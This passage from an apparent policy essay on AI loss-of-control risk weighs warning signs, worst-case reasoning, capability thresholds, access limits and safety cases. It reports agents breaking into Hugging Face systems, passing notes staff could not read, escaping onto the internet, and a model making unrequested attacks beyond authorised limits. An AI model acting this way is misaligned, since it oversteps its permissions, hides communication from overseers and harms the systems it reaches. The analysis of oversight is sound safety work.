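The method also works best when preparations are slow. An army needs days or weeks to move its tanks, but OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems within hours. A list of signs would have been more useful weeks earlier, when OpenAI's staff saw the agents' notes to each other without understanding them. Israeli analysts had similarly seen the Egyptian army and thought it was on exercise.

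A method borrowed from intelligence agencies isn't necessarily proven. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the National Intelligence University, found little agreement among American agencies about what warning is, and no theory of how to do it. The seven signs are still a sensible list of what to look for. But seeing each of them once in a laboratory doesn't show how often any of them occurs, and the expected loss depends on that frequency.

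### Does the worst case justify anything?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority. Some AI safety researchers go further. *Threat Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that when several possible results of training would satisfy the training objective equally well, bad luck will produce the most dangerous one. The post defends this "quasi-worst-case assumption" by arguing that larger systems may differ drastically from those researchers have studied.

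Critics reply that this style of reasoning can justify anything. If human extinction counts as a billion units of harm, a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of 1,000 units, enough to justify almost any precaution. The same arithmetic can justify building AI as fast as possible, in case only a superintelligence could stop a future plague that would otherwise kill everyone. Because the reasoning supports both banning AI and racing to build it, it isn't much use for choosing between them.

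People who plan for the worst case may also forget that their response has a worst case of its own. Stigler (2016), of the US Naval War College, gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened the United States with only a fraction of the nuclear force that NATO could use against the Soviet Union. President Kennedy confronted Moscow over them although he put the chance of war at "between one in three and even". By some estimates, a nuclear war could have killed more than 200 million people. Those figures imply an expected death toll of more than 66 million. Kennedy may have had good reasons to accept that risk, but he couldn't have found them by considering only what the missiles might do.

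Worst-case reasoning is sound when the precaution causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Architects put fire doors in a school without first estimating how many pupils might start a fire. Likewise, nobody has to know an agent's intent before refusing it a password it doesn't need. A moratorium on AI research would be far more disruptive, so its supporters need evidence that the probability of disaster is more than negligible. The incidents of 2026 provide such evidence for break-ins, but much less for extinction.

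It is also reasonable to be more cautious than the expected loss alone would justify when a loss would be permanent. A family pays more to insure its house than it expects to lose in fires, because it couldn't afford to rebuild. On that view, the 5 per cent argument gives governments a persuasive reason to pay attention, which is all that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues claim for it. It doesn't establish which measures are worth taking.

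### What the rules measure

AI companies' safety policies rely heavily on capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which a company promises extra safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Roughly speaking, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level.

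Thresholds of this kind make sense for misuse. A company that sells a model to millions of people can assume that some of them are criminals, so the intent factor in Singer's formula is never zero and the company has to limit what they can do with it. OpenAI released Astra within days of calling it Critical, but according to its launch document, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

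The thresholds are much less informative about what a model will do unasked. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been classed as Critical even if it had never made an unrequested attack in any test. OpenAI reportedly shelved the model because of its tendency to stray outside authorised limits, which no cybersecurity threshold measures.

Google DeepMind's policy partly addresses this. Stix and colleagues cite it as an example of a commitment to assess abilities that could help a system "undermine human control". If a model can't deceive its overseers or evade their monitoring, its intentions matter much less. Assessing these abilities is therefore a sound way to clear weak systems, such as the one in the table that could do at most 20 units of harm. It doesn't help with a model that exceeds the threshold, because the company then has to know how the model is inclined to use those abilities.

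The European Union's Code of Practice requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. Besides a model's capabilities, they have to consider its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what it can reach) as sources of risk. But there is no agreed limit on how much of a propensity is acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 could help supply the evidence for setting one, because it requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control.

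Researchers disagree about which capabilities and propensities are dangerous, so Stix and colleagues propose that policymakers start with what people can control, namely the deployment context, affordances and permissions. For an agent that answers a hospital's letters, the deployment context is the hospital and the job, the affordances include an email account and perhaps the patients' records, and the permissions determine whether it can send a letter without a doctor's approval. The hospital would ask whether the setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to other systems. It would then consider whether the agent needs each tool, list everything the tool makes possible, and grant only the permissions the job requires.

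The main advantage of this approach is that it works even when the agent's intent is unknown. In the worked example, restricting the system's access so that it could do at most 20 units of harm would keep the expected loss at or below 2 for any propensity in the range. Restricting access also protects against faults unrelated to the system's goals. Stix and colleagues point out that even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction, and they expect that society will eventually give AI enough access for a malfunction to be disastrous.

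But the judgment can't ignore capability altogether, because a skilled system may find ways to act that its owners didn't list, as OpenAI's test agents did when they got onto the internet. The more capable the agent, the less a hospital can rely on its own list of what the agent can do.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases, which can combine these different kinds of evidence. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. The burden of proof is on the developer, who might argue that the system isn't able to do serious harm, that its surroundings would stop it, or that it has no inclination to try. The first argument gets harder to make as models become more capable, so more depends on the other two.

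A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe. A company whose agents have done millions of jobs without a disaster could easily make the same assumption. Its safety case should therefore go to an outsider who can test the model, read the records of earlier incidents and refuse permission to use the model.
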